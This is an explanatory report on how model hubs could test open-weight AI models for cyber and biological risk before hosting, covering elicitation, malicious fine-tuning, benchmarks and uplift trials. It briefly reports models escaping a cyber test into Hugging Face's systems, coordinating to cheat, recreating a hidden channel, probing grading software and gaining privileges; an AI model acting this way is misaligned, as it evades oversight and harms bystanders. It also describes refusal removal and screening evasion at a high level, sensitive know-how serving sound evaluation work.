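# Who could judge the risk of AI models before a model hub hosts them

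## What a check before hosting has to establish

A model hub is a website where anyone can upload AI models and the public can download them. The dominant one is Hugging Face, but GitHub, a general site for software, and Civitai, which specialises in image generators, also host models. People mainly upload a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A model whose weights anyone can download, run and alter is called an open-weight model. These sites are very useful to researchers and businesses, but they might also help someone break into a network or grow a pathogen. A hub worried about this could require a pre-hosting check, which is a test of what a model can do, completed before its weights go public. The judge who runs the check and gives the verdict the hub acts on could be the model's developer, the hub's own staff, a government AI institute (a state body that tests models)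 or an independent evaluator (a tester outside government that neither developed the model nor hosts it). Which of them could do this depends on what the check has to establish.

### What happens now

A user can easily upload a model by opening an account, creating a repository (a folder with a public page), sending the files and making the page visible. Anyone can then download them. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes a 2022 case in which the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained an open language model on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board and put the result, GPT-4chan, on Hugging Face. The company had no content policy for such a case. Three days later its chief executive criticised the model on the model's page, but offered to leave it up if Kilcher added disclaimers and switched off the one-click demo. Staff later blocked access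 altogether.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, whose page advertised it for offensive cyber operations, according to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. Other models from the same uploader stayed up, including one that supposedly refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Reading the first model's page before hosting it would have been enough to stop it.

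No major hub appears to check models for dangerous capabilities before hosting them today, though the evidence is mostly a lack of reports of such checks. Gorwa and Veale looked at Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai and found licensing, access restrictions, automated content moderation and open policy development, none of which measures what a model can do. Their survey is nearly three years old. More recently, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, the European non-profit AI Forensics "found virtually no safeguards" against people uploading tools for sexual deepfakes to Spaces, Hugging Face's area for running demos. That finding is only indirect evidence, because it concerns demos rather than model weights. A hub could test models without announcing it, but one that lets through a model advertised for attacks probably doesn't.

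Removing a model from a hub does not undo its release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o excessively flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million monthly downloads, because copies are on other people's machines. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* acknowledges that halting downloads can still slow a model's spread.

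### How many models, and how many new ones

Hugging Face hosted 2.43 million public model repositories in January 2026 and 2.96 million in August, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*. That is a net gain of roughly 2,500 a day. Growth has sped up. By AI World's count, the first million models took over 1,000 days from March 2022, and the second million took 335.

A large share of these, and probably most, are derivatives, which people make by altering an existing model. They may train it further on new examples (fine-tuning) or compress it to run on a smaller machine (quantization). Alibaba has released more than 460 models in its Qwen family and counts over 300,000 derivatives of them, Fortune (2026) reported. Hugging Face's own count, quoted by Constellation Research, is 151,448 on the hub, growing by 180 to 210 a day. Even that is over 300 derivatives for every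 original. Important new originals are much rarer. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026), a release report that draws on the hub's data, lists 15 notable releases between 16 June and 14 July 2026, when the hub would have gained some 70,000 repositories at its average pace. "Notable" is the compiler's word and the true number of originals is surely higher, but the gap between 15 and 70,000 is several orders of magnitude.

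Nobody can reliably separate the two kinds. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one critical metadata field missing or wrong, so a hub that relied on uploaders to declare what their model derives from would often be misinformed. A hub also can't exempt the models that few people want. According to theCUBE Research, 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, but a hub learns which ones only after hosting them, and someone capable of misusing a model needs to download it only once.

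A thorough check is feasible only for a small number of models, mainly large new originals, and its verdict would somehow have to cover the models later derived from them.

### The check, step by step

When a developer submits such an original, the judge needs private access to the weights themselves, because testing a model only through its inputs and outputs leaves out what someone could do by modifying it, as the UK AI Security Institute points out. The judge also needs enough secure storage to hold them. The largest open models of 2026 reached 2.78 trillion parameters, according to theCUBE Research, which is over five terabytes at two bytes each. If the weights leak from the judge, the check will have caused the release it was meant to govern. The judge also has to record a digital fingerprint of the files, and the hub has to publish exactly those files, because an uploader can change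 a model after it has been checked. GIGAZINE's *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* describes an uploader who published two models containing inactive malicious code, and only on 26 November 2026 changed the chat template, the wrapper that formats a conversation for the model, so that the code would run. A later change to the files could alter a model's capabilities too, in which case the verdict may be too lenient. The verdict can also be too strict, if the developer submitted a stronger draft than the one it means to release.

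Next the judge has to run the model correctly. The software needed to run a new design may be unfinished, and a wrong chat template, a bug or crude compression can make a strong model look weak. Most of these mistakes lead the judge to underestimate the risk, since bugs seldom make a model more capable. The judge can also overestimate it by testing the full model when the upload is a heavily compressed version that performs worse. A sensible precaution is to reproduce the developer's published scores on harmless benchmarks before testing for dangerous capabilities.

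A model that runs properly may still perform far below its best. Elicitation means getting it to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, stresses that performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, time and the user's skill. A failed test therefore shows only that this tester, with this set-up, did not get the model to succeed. Elicitation needs skilled engineers and enough computing time to let the model try repeatedly. The verdict will be too lenient if testers do too little of it, and too strict if they give hints that no real misuser could supply, because they then credit the model with their own expertise.

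The next step is malicious fine-tuning, in which the judge trains the model further, as a determined misuser might, to learn how capable it could become. OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models before releasing them. The UK AI Security Institute calls worst-case testing of this kind "a crucial step for open-weight releases". The judge needs training hardware, suitable data and people who know how to use both. If it skips this step, it has judged only the released version, which misusers could make more capable. If it spends a sum that only a leading laboratory could afford, it may refuse a model over a danger that comes mostly from the trainer's money and data. The judge therefore has to decide what kind of misuser to imitate and how large a budget to assume.

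This step also determines how many models a verdict covers. If the judge has trained an original model about as hard as any likely uploader would, the verdict covers most derivatives in advance, and the hub can focus on the few that involve much more training or new data. Without this step, the risk of each of the thousands of derivatives remains unknown. Derivatives also make up a large share of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of downloads to fine-tuned models and another 16% to models that have had continued pretraining, a longer and broader kind of further training.

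### Why refusals are poor evidence

A model's refusal of a harmful request does not establish that the model is safe to host. Refusals come from safeguards, meaning whatever makes the model refuse or block harmful requests, and users of an open-weight model control its safeguards. Some are filters in the software around the model, which Casper and colleagues call trivial to disable. Others are refusals trained into the weights. The UK AI Security Institute reports that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to defeat current methods for making that training hard to undo.

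A judge has to remove a model's trained refusals before testing it, or the verdict will be far too lenient. A model that refuses every question in a biology exam scores zero, but that score doesn't predict how a version without refusals will do a week after release. People often make such versions, which are called "uncensored" or, in uploaders' jargon, "abliterated". Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels of this sort in July 2026, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). When Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, the model complied with every harmful request, 何 reports.

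A model's risk depends on its knowledge and abilities, so it is also a mistake to treat the word "uncensored" as a sign of danger. A small model with no refusals will answer anything, but often badly. For the same reason, missing knowledge deserves more credit than refusal. The UK AI Security Institute, with EleutherAI and Oxford, found that removing harmful material from the training data could be more than ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added afterwards. Casper and colleagues caution that results have been mixed, and that filtering may not work where harmful and useful skills overlap closely, as in hacking and defending networks. A judge could reasonably count such filtering in a model's favour, but only after trying to train the knowledge back in.

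### From test scores to a verdict

The judge tests the model at its strongest in each dangerous domain, mainly cyberattack and biology. High scores alone are not enough to judge the risk, since a model that explains uranium enrichment perfectly still doesn't supply centrifuges. CSIS proposes that a test should specify the harmful outcome, the kind of actor who wants it, what that actor already has, and which obstacle the model removes. The judge needs to measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with the other resources they have. Uplift differs between a novice, who may lack the laboratory as well as the knowledge, and a trained specialist who lacks only one piece of what the task requires.

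Measuring uplift well requires people who know how attacks and experiments fail in practice. Without them, a judge may overestimate the risk by mistaking a convincing written plan for a working weapon, or underestimate it by choosing questions that miss the step where misusers get stuck. The tests also need secure facilities. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in one of its cyber evaluations had broken out of their isolated environment and into Hugging Face's systems.

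The judge then works out the model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that of the models and information people can already get. GLM-5.3 is a useful yardstick. According to 何, Anthropic found that it built working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. A new model that succeeded in 13% would add little risk, while one that succeeded in 60% would add a good deal. To make the comparison, the judge needs an up-to-date set of rival models, uncensored and tested with equal effort. The verdict will be too strict if the set is out of date or leaves out models that other hubs already offer. It will be too lenient if the set includes closed models, which people can use only through their developers' services, because a developer can monitor those for misuse and withdraw them.

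If a hub accepts any model about as dangerous as the last one it accepted, small increases in risk can add up to a large one without any single check detecting it. A hub could guard against this by comparing each model with a baseline from a fixed date as well as the current one. It would then sometimes refuse a model when an equally dangerous one is easy to download elsewhere, and it's not obvious that such a refusal protects anyone.

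The check ends with a verdict. The hub might publish the weights, limit them to known users for a while, or decline them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found no commonly adopted standard for when advanced weights should go public, so one company can freely publish a model of a kind another would withhold as dangerous. A hub can correct an overly strict verdict by hosting the model later, but it cannot correct an overly lenient one, which argues for caution in doubtful cases. There are also reasons to limit that caution. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, let outsiders do safety research on a system near the frontier, and a developer whom one hub turns away can go to another.

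### Five demands on a judge

These steps call for five things, and a judge who lacks any one of them will fail at an identifiable point.

1. Domain knowledge. Someone must be able to tell a real step towards an attack or a pathogen from an impressive answer, and know what misusers can already do without the model.
2. Technical means. The judge needs the hardware and engineers to run very large models, elicit their best performance, fine-tune them and keep the tests contained.
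3. Independence. Nearly every step leaves room for discretion, and the cheap choice is usually the lenient one: fewer attempts, a smaller training budget, an easier comparison. A judge who gains from publication has a reason to stop early, and nobody outside can see from the score alone that it did.
4. Legal authority to hold dangerous material. The check can produce working exploits, hazardous biological detail and, through malicious fine-tuning, a model worse than the one the developer sent in. The judge must be allowed to make and keep such things, and able to guard them.
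5. Speed. Originals arrive every few days and derivatives by the thousand. A developer who waits too long may publish elsewhere, and by then the comparison with other models may be out of date as well.

The demands conflict. Deeper elicitation takes longer, and the people who know a model best and could test it fastest usually work for the company that wants to release it.

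## What it takes to judge cyber capability

A cyberattack happens entirely on computers, so a judge can let a model attempt something close to a real attack on a copy of a system and see how far it gets. Testers mostly use three kinds of test. Capture-the-flag puzzles measure single hacking skills. Exploit-development benchmarks measure how much control a model can gain by exploiting a known software flaw. Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, measure whether it can carry out an attack from start to finish. A model can do well on one test and badly on another. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing institute, reports that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 once took over a whole simulated network but did not fully exploit any of 41 browser flaws.

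### Capture-the-flag puzzles

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the model has to exploit a weakness in a small target system and recover a hidden piece of text, the "flag", which proves that it got in. Marking is automatic, so a judge can run hundreds of puzzles. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) drew on a set of 285 puzzles from a platform at Arizona State University.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sorts its puzzles by how much experience a person would need to solve them. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, 18 of the 70 puzzles it uses for comparisons over time are for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 are for people with one to three years in the field, 19 for three to ten years and 8 for more than ten. These levels give a judge a rough idea of whose skills a model could replace,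 which is a first step towards estimating uplift.

The puzzles leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists a lack of realism, limited complexity and poor representation of defenders' monitoring. Real attackers have to link dozens of steps across many machines, as UK AISI points out, while a puzzle tests one skill at a time. The best closed models can also solve nearly all of UK AISI's puzzles. Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved the six longest on every attempt, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* A judge with only these puzzles could tell that an open-weight model had caught up with Mythos Preview, but not whether it was much better.

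### Exploit development

An exploit is a program or input that uses a software flaw to give an attacker control they shouldn't have. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) criticize most existing tests for counting a crash as a success, although crashing a program is far easier than taking control of it. Their benchmark measures how far a model gets from causing a crash to taking control.

It uses 41 flaws, all reported since the start of 2024, in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. V8 is a deliberately hard target, and Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher to submit a working exploit for a flaw of this kind. The model receives the vulnerable software, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, then has 300 turns to work. Its 16 milestones fall into five tiers: reaching the faulty code, triggering the flaw, gaining limited control inside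 the engine's protected area, gaining control outside it, and running code of the attacker's choice. A program checks each milestone using values that change at random, so the model gets no credit for claiming success or pasting a remembered answer.

Lee and Brumley tested eight publicly available models and Mythos Preview. In the main set-up, none of the eight ran its own code, while Mythos Preview did so on 18 of the 41 flaws. A pass-or-fail test would have given all eight a zero. With milestones, a judge can see that three of them never got beyond triggering a flaw, while GPT-5.5 reached the fourth tier twice. This helps in a pre-hosting check because a model that stops just short of full control may get there with some fine-tuning or a better set-up.

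The benchmark gives the model the flaw, so a high score doesn't show that the model can find new ones. Lee and Brumley also don't grade whether an exploit would work on a machine set up differently, or whether someone could turn it into a usable weapon. They warn against reading the scores as the rate at which real attacks would succeed. A high score does suggest that the model could help people attack computers whose owners haven't yet installed a published patch.

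### Cyber ranges

"The Last Ones" is a range that UK AISI built to imitate a corporate network. It has about 20 machines in four separate sections. A complete attack has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold inside the network, and its score is the number of steps it completes before it runs out of tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The usual limit is 100 million tokens per attempt. To do well, the model has to plan, remember what it has found and recover from its mistakes over a long period, none of which a short puzzle requires.

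The range is easier to attack than a well-run network. It has no defenders or defensive software, actions that would set off an alarm have no consequences, and its builders deliberately included a route to the end. CAISI therefore concludes that a completed run shows only that the model can attack small, weakly defended business systems if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

UK AISI's newer range, Zero Energy, has no planted attack route and much stronger protection. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Even this range had no human defenders, and some Windows security features were turned off because they didn't work well in the simulation. Success on either range is therefore good evidence that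 a model can carry out a long attack, but much weaker evidence that it could beat a competent security team.

### Where the expertise goes

Anyone who can run a large model can download ExploitBench and get a score. But it takes expertise to build tests that measure the right thing and to tell when a score is wrong.

Cyber tests are slow to build. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and models solved it the first time UK AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). UK AISI had help from SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security design. Even so, a mistake in the router's configuration let the models bypass the outer machines. A less experienced team would presumably make more such mistakes and might not notice them.

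Experts also have to judge how hard each task is, and they can be wrong. UK AISI has timed people on just over a third of its puzzles and relies on estimates for the rest. Lee and Brumley describe a route to an exploit that Lee and another specialist had privately discussed and rejected as too complex to carry out reliably, but Mythos Preview carried it out. A judge who relies on a specialist's sense of what is feasible may therefore set the wrong threshold, though a judge without a specialist is unlikely to do better.

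A model's score also depends on the tools and prompts used in the test. In one version of ExploitBench, the software running the test reminded models to submit their partial work and told them to continue when they stopped early. With these reminders, GPT-5.5 reached the third tier on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures. No single set-up works best for every model, so a judge has to try several. A hub comparing two published scores has to check whether the testers used the same set-up.

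Token budgets cause a similar problem. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined how scores rose as models used more tokens. It counted a model as still improving if, at the token limit, its score was rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, all ten models examined on capture-the-flag puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens, as were three of the five examined on The Last Ones at 100 million. These models' scores were therefore low partly because of the token limit.

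UK AISI nevertheless limits models to 2.5 million tokens per puzzle when it tracks progress over time, because without a limit the best models succeed too often for it to measure a trend. The limit is reasonable for comparing models, but a hub wants to know what a determined misuser could achieve. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets. A hub could then use the low-budget results to judge what people with little money could do, and the high-budget results for criminal groups or states.

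CAISI wanted to make sure that it didn't underrate GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, by running it badly. It therefore ran the model on its own servers with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced the developer's scores on two benchmarks. It used a compressed version because the developer seemed to serve that version to users. Even leaving out a prompt that the developer recommended for mathematics lowered GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics tests by 5–10%.

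Testers who depend on someone else's servers have less control. A Security, an Israeli company, had to fix the route it used to reach a DeepSeek model after earlier runs through another provider went wrong, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The British and American institutes had to cut back their tests of Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted. A judge with private access to the weights avoids these problems.

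Finally, a judge has to read the record of what the model did as well as its score. Irregular, a commercial testing company, examined the runs in which GLM-5.3 found flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of these successes. In some runs, comparing the altered code with the original it remembered gave the model an early clue, while in others the comparison only confirmed a flaw it had already found. A judge who looked only at the success rate would overestimate how well the model finds flaws in unfamiliar software.

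Partial success is harder to interpret. GLM-5.2 kept pace with a stronger closed model up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. UK AISI couldn't tell from this whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. If planning was the obstacle, a skilled human operator could do the planning, making the model more dangerous than its score suggests.

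Even the way testers count successes can change a model's score. Lee and Brumley credit a model with a flaw if any of three attempts succeeds, which gives Mythos Preview 18 of 41, or 44%. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic counted every attempt separately and got 56 of 410, or 14%. The two set-ups may have differed in other ways too, but a hub that compared a new model's best-of-three score with Anthropic's figure could easily refuse a model no better than those already available.

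### One success in ten attempts

Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. This gives an estimated success rate of 10%, but ten attempts are too few to be confident in that estimate. An exact 95% interval gives the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result. Let *p* be the chance of success on each attempt, and assume the attempts are independent.

The lower end is the value of *p* at which one or more successes in ten would happen only 2.5% of the time:

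1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.3%.

The upper end is the value at which one success or none would happen only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰ + 10*p*(1 − *p*)⁹ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 45%.

So the model might finish the range about once in 400 attempts or nearly every other time.

A hub could still conclude that the model can complete the attack under these conditions, provided that someone has read the transcript and ruled out a shortcut. It could also conclude that the model is probably less reliable than the best closed models that CAISI cites for comparison, which finished in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. If two models were equally good, a gap as large as 1 against 7 would appear by chance about 2% of the time, and a gap as large as 1 against 6 about 6% of the time.

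The hub could not conclude that success is rare. Twenty attempts would give about a 5% chance of at least one success if the true success rate is at the bottom of the interval, and near certainty if it is at the top. On a real network, failed attempts might alert the defenders and make later ones harder. The Last Ones has no such penalty, so it can't show how much this would matter.

It would also be a mistake to clear a model because it failed all ten attempts. The same method gives an upper limit of about 31% for zero successes in ten, and it would take 72 failures in a row to bring that limit below 5%. The interval accounts only for random variation between attempts, not for a token budget that was too small or for differences between the range and real networks.

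Whether ten attempts are enough depends on the hub's rule. If the hub refuses any model that can complete the range at all, one genuine success is enough to refuse it. If the hub refuses models that succeed more than 20% of the time, one success in ten attempts doesn't show whether the model is over the limit, and the judge should run more. Ten successes in 100 attempts would give an interval of about 5% to 18%, which is entirely below the limit.

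### The lag behind closed models as a warning

In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber capability. For each new open-weight model, it found a closed model that performed about as well and compared their release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on the puzzles and a closed model from November 2025 on the ranges. UK AISI trusts the comparison on ranges less because it has fewer of them. The gap seems to have shrunk from the 6 to 10 months that UK AISI had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

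Other estimates are similar. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier on an index from the research group Epoch AI. UK AISI had cautioned that its own estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would match Mythos Preview's unusually large jump. GLM-5.3 came out only four or five months after Mythos Preview, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it too could build complete exploits on its own. The lag therefore did not grow, at least on that skill.

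Because of the lag, a judge who sees a closed model do something alarming can plan for an open-weight model to do the same in roughly half a year. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre reasons this way when he says that open models will probably reach capabilities comparable to GPT-6 Astra's during 2027. But if a harder range takes five months to build, as Zero Energy did, a judge who starts only after closed models have solved the old one will finish at about the time the first comparable open-weight model arrives.

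The lag is much less useful for judging a particular model. It describes the best open-weight models on average, and a developer could release one that is further ahead. The lag also varies with the task. In A Security's test of finding planted flaws in web applications, an open-weight DeepSeek model found more than any of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, although the company didn't test the strongest closed models. A hub that approved a model because dangerous open-weight models weren't expected for another three months would be relying on the trend instead of testing the model.

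Someone also has to keep measuring the lag by testing each new closed model with its safeguards off, which requires the developer's cooperation. Hubs and most outside testers can't count on that cooperation, so they depend on the institutes to publish their results.

### Keeping the test contained

A competent judge of cyber capability must be able to contain the models it tests. In a cyber test, the model tries to attack systems, often with its safeguards disabled, and a serious judge will also have trained it to attack better. In 2026, models reached real systems several times during cyber tests, including tests run by an outside contractor. A judge that lets this happen harms people who never agreed to take part, and Hugging Face has already been one of the victims.

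Judging cyber capability takes more than cutting off internet access once. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, models in training used shared infrastructure to coordinate and cheat on tasks that were accidentally impossible, weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI patched the immediate holes and resumed training. Within days the models had recreated their communication channel, which they later used during the attack. A more careful team would have stopped after the first episode to find out what the models were doing.

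Even experienced testers have trouble running these tests securely. An incident report from UK AISI describes models behaving in ways it had not authorised during an exercise in which seven models attempted two of its ranges over 122 runs. Lee and Brumley's audit of their main runs found 19 serious cases in which a model tried to inspect the grading software or gain extra privileges, though their restrictions blocked all of them. The router mistake in Zero Energy only made the test easier, but a similar mistake at the boundary of the range could have let a model out.

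The judge therefore needs people who can secure the test environment against the model, watch the runs live and stop one quickly. It also needs a plan for handling any new security flaws the model finds. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices. Irregular has to report these to the people who can fix them and keep the details secret until they do, and a hub's judge would have the same duty.

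### Who has these skills

Only a few kinds of organisation have shown that they can do most of this work. UK AISI builds cyber ranges, and CAISI runs large open-weight models on its own servers. Irregular has its own suites of attack scenarios. Leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have teams that test their own models and sometimes their rivals'. University researchers such as Lee and Brumley can build excellent benchmarks, and companies such as SpecterOps know how to attack and defend real networks. But both groups may lack the hardware or staff to test every important new model.

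There is no good count of the people involved, but these organisations depend on each other in ways that suggest there are few. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together, their published results were based on one benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University and one range from UK AISI. In May 2026, UK AISI had only two ranges and little data on how long its longest puzzles take humans. It brought in a private company to help build its hardest range.

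A hub could borrow some of this expertise. ExploitBench's code is public, so a small team of capable engineers could run it on a new model and get a meaningful result. But developers can also train their models on it. Lee and Brumley designed the benchmark for training as well as testing, and transcripts of the public models' attempts are on Hugging Face. A model trained on this material may score higher than its general ability warrants. A judge therefore needs tests that developers haven't seen, and must keep replacing them as models improve.

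## What it takes to judge biological capability

A judge can test a model's hacking ability by letting it attack a simulated network, but nobody can responsibly make a dangerous pathogen to test whether a model's instructions work. Testers therefore use harmless organisms or written questions about laboratory work, and have to infer how much the model would help with a dangerous pathogen.

Laboratory work also depends on skill that nobody has fully written down, which biologists call tacit knowledge. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, gives the example of pipetting, or moving small, exact amounts of liquid, which students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to get right. A model could reproduce every published protocol and still be of little use to someone who lacks the skill to carry them out. A judge who has never worked in a laboratory may not notice when a well-written protocol omits the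 step where people usually fail.

The test material can be dangerous too. A question about why a pathogen won't grow, published with its answer, might help an attacker. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) argue in *ABC-Bench* that a test should measure skills an attacker could use while revealing as little dangerous information as possible. Some testers avoid the problem by asking only about related skills, so they learn about the most dangerous steps indirectly.

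The available evidence can be roughly ranked by how closely it resembles real misuse, from multiple-choice questions at the bottom to laboratory trials at the top. The more realistic kinds usually take more expert time.

### Multiple-choice questions

A program can mark multiple-choice answers, so a judge can test a new model without a biologist. Writing the questions is the expensive part. METR (2026), an American non-profit that tests AI models, puts the cost of LAB-Bench, a well-known set of questions on biology research, at $2.9 million.

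RAND, an American research organisation, tested 39 models on eight existing public benchmarks and compared their scores with people's scores on the same questions (Dev, Teague and colleagues, *Toward Comprehensive Benchmarking of the Biological Knowledge of Frontier Large Language Models*, 2025). Two of the models had been altered to remove their safeguards. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites the study among those in which models matched or sometimes beat human experts.

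A hub could benefit from copying this design, since a judge needs uncensored models to compare a new upload with. The human baselines are harder to use because they depend on who took the test, how much time they had and what they could look up. Beating a biologist on exam questions also doesn't show that a model can do the biologist's job.

Picking the right answer from a list is easier than knowing what to ask, and it involves no experiment. A developer could also train a model on published questions. Some participants in Zhang and colleagues' study found questions from two public benchmarks posted online in full.

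As METR points out, a company could once help rule out a serious risk by showing that its model did worse than experts on these tests. Models now beat experts on most of them, so a strong new model will probably score high, and the judge will learn little from the result. A low score is still reassuring if the judge has removed the model's refusals and run it properly.

### Troubleshooting questions

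SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure something closer to laboratory experience. Its 322 questions are mostly about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model must select all the true ones and no false ones. A random guess is correct about once in 16 tries with four statements and about once in 1,000 with ten.

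This marking scheme makes scores look low. About three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on questions in their own areas, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. By May 2026 the latest models scored 55% to 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists.

METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) cost $0.4 million. Much of this is expert time. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so one human answer to each of the 322 questions would take about 80 to 160 hours, on top of the time spent writing and reviewing the questions.

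Judges often use only part of the VCT. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used a version of 279 questions and left out the 172 that require images. Experts scored 21.1% on the remaining questions, so these were no easier for them, but they can't show whether a model could tell from a photograph what was killing cells. The VCT also excludes explicitly hazardous material. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test measures the danger more directly, with questions about pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons.

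Both tests use the questions an expert would ask, in an expert's language. A novice might not know which detail of a failed experiment matters, and would then ask the model a vaguer question and get a worse answer.

### Long tasks on a computer

A tester can give a model software tools and a task to complete instead of asking it questions. ABC-Bench has three such tasks: designing DNA fragments that a laboratory can join, disguising fragments so that a DNA supplier's safety screening misses them, and writing code for a laboratory robot.

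Liu and colleagues collected 175 hours of work from biologists with doctorates or similar experience, who had up to five hours for each task and earned $200 for finishing it. The biologists averaged 33%, 22% and 20% on the three tasks, and every model tested beat the median expert on all three. But some of the experts' mistakes were in programming rather than biology, so the comparison probably overstates the models' advantage. The models did worst at disguising fragments, for which there is no published method.

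Liu and colleagues also ran some of the robot code in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the instructions, a human assistant gave it any error messages, and the robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three experiments. This slightly weakens the argument from tacit knowledge, since a robot's pipetting doesn't depend on the user's manual skill. But joining DNA with a commercial kit is routine, and growing a virus involves much more.

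A program can't check the answers to some questions, so an expert has to read what the model wrote. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports a very small test in which Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist, marked several models' reports on a harmless question about preparing clinical samples. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each got 85% at their highest settings, and Kimi K3 got 75% at a lower one. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5 also got 75%, and Opus 5.5 refused to answer. Running the models cost $4.59 in total, so Quick's time was presumably the main expense. One expert marking one question isn't enough to rank models, but the result suggests that a hub shouldn't assume open-weight models are far behind in biology.

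A tester can also measure uplift directly by giving people the tasks and letting only some of them use models. Zhang and colleagues did this with 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.4-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

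On the VCT, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without them, while experts scored 22%. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help. Models made no clear difference on only one test, a virology design task for which both groups received the key published paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models help less when people already have the right source. If so, a judge's estimate of uplift could depend heavily on what the group without models is allowed to read.

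### Trials in a laboratory

Testing whether a model helps people do experiments requires putting people in a laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Staff who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a common procedure, either with a model and the internet or with the internet alone. The researchers think the important question is whether a model can supply practical skill, since knowledge alone won't produce a dangerous biological agent.

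*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience tried to learn the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no protocols or teaching. Of these people, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

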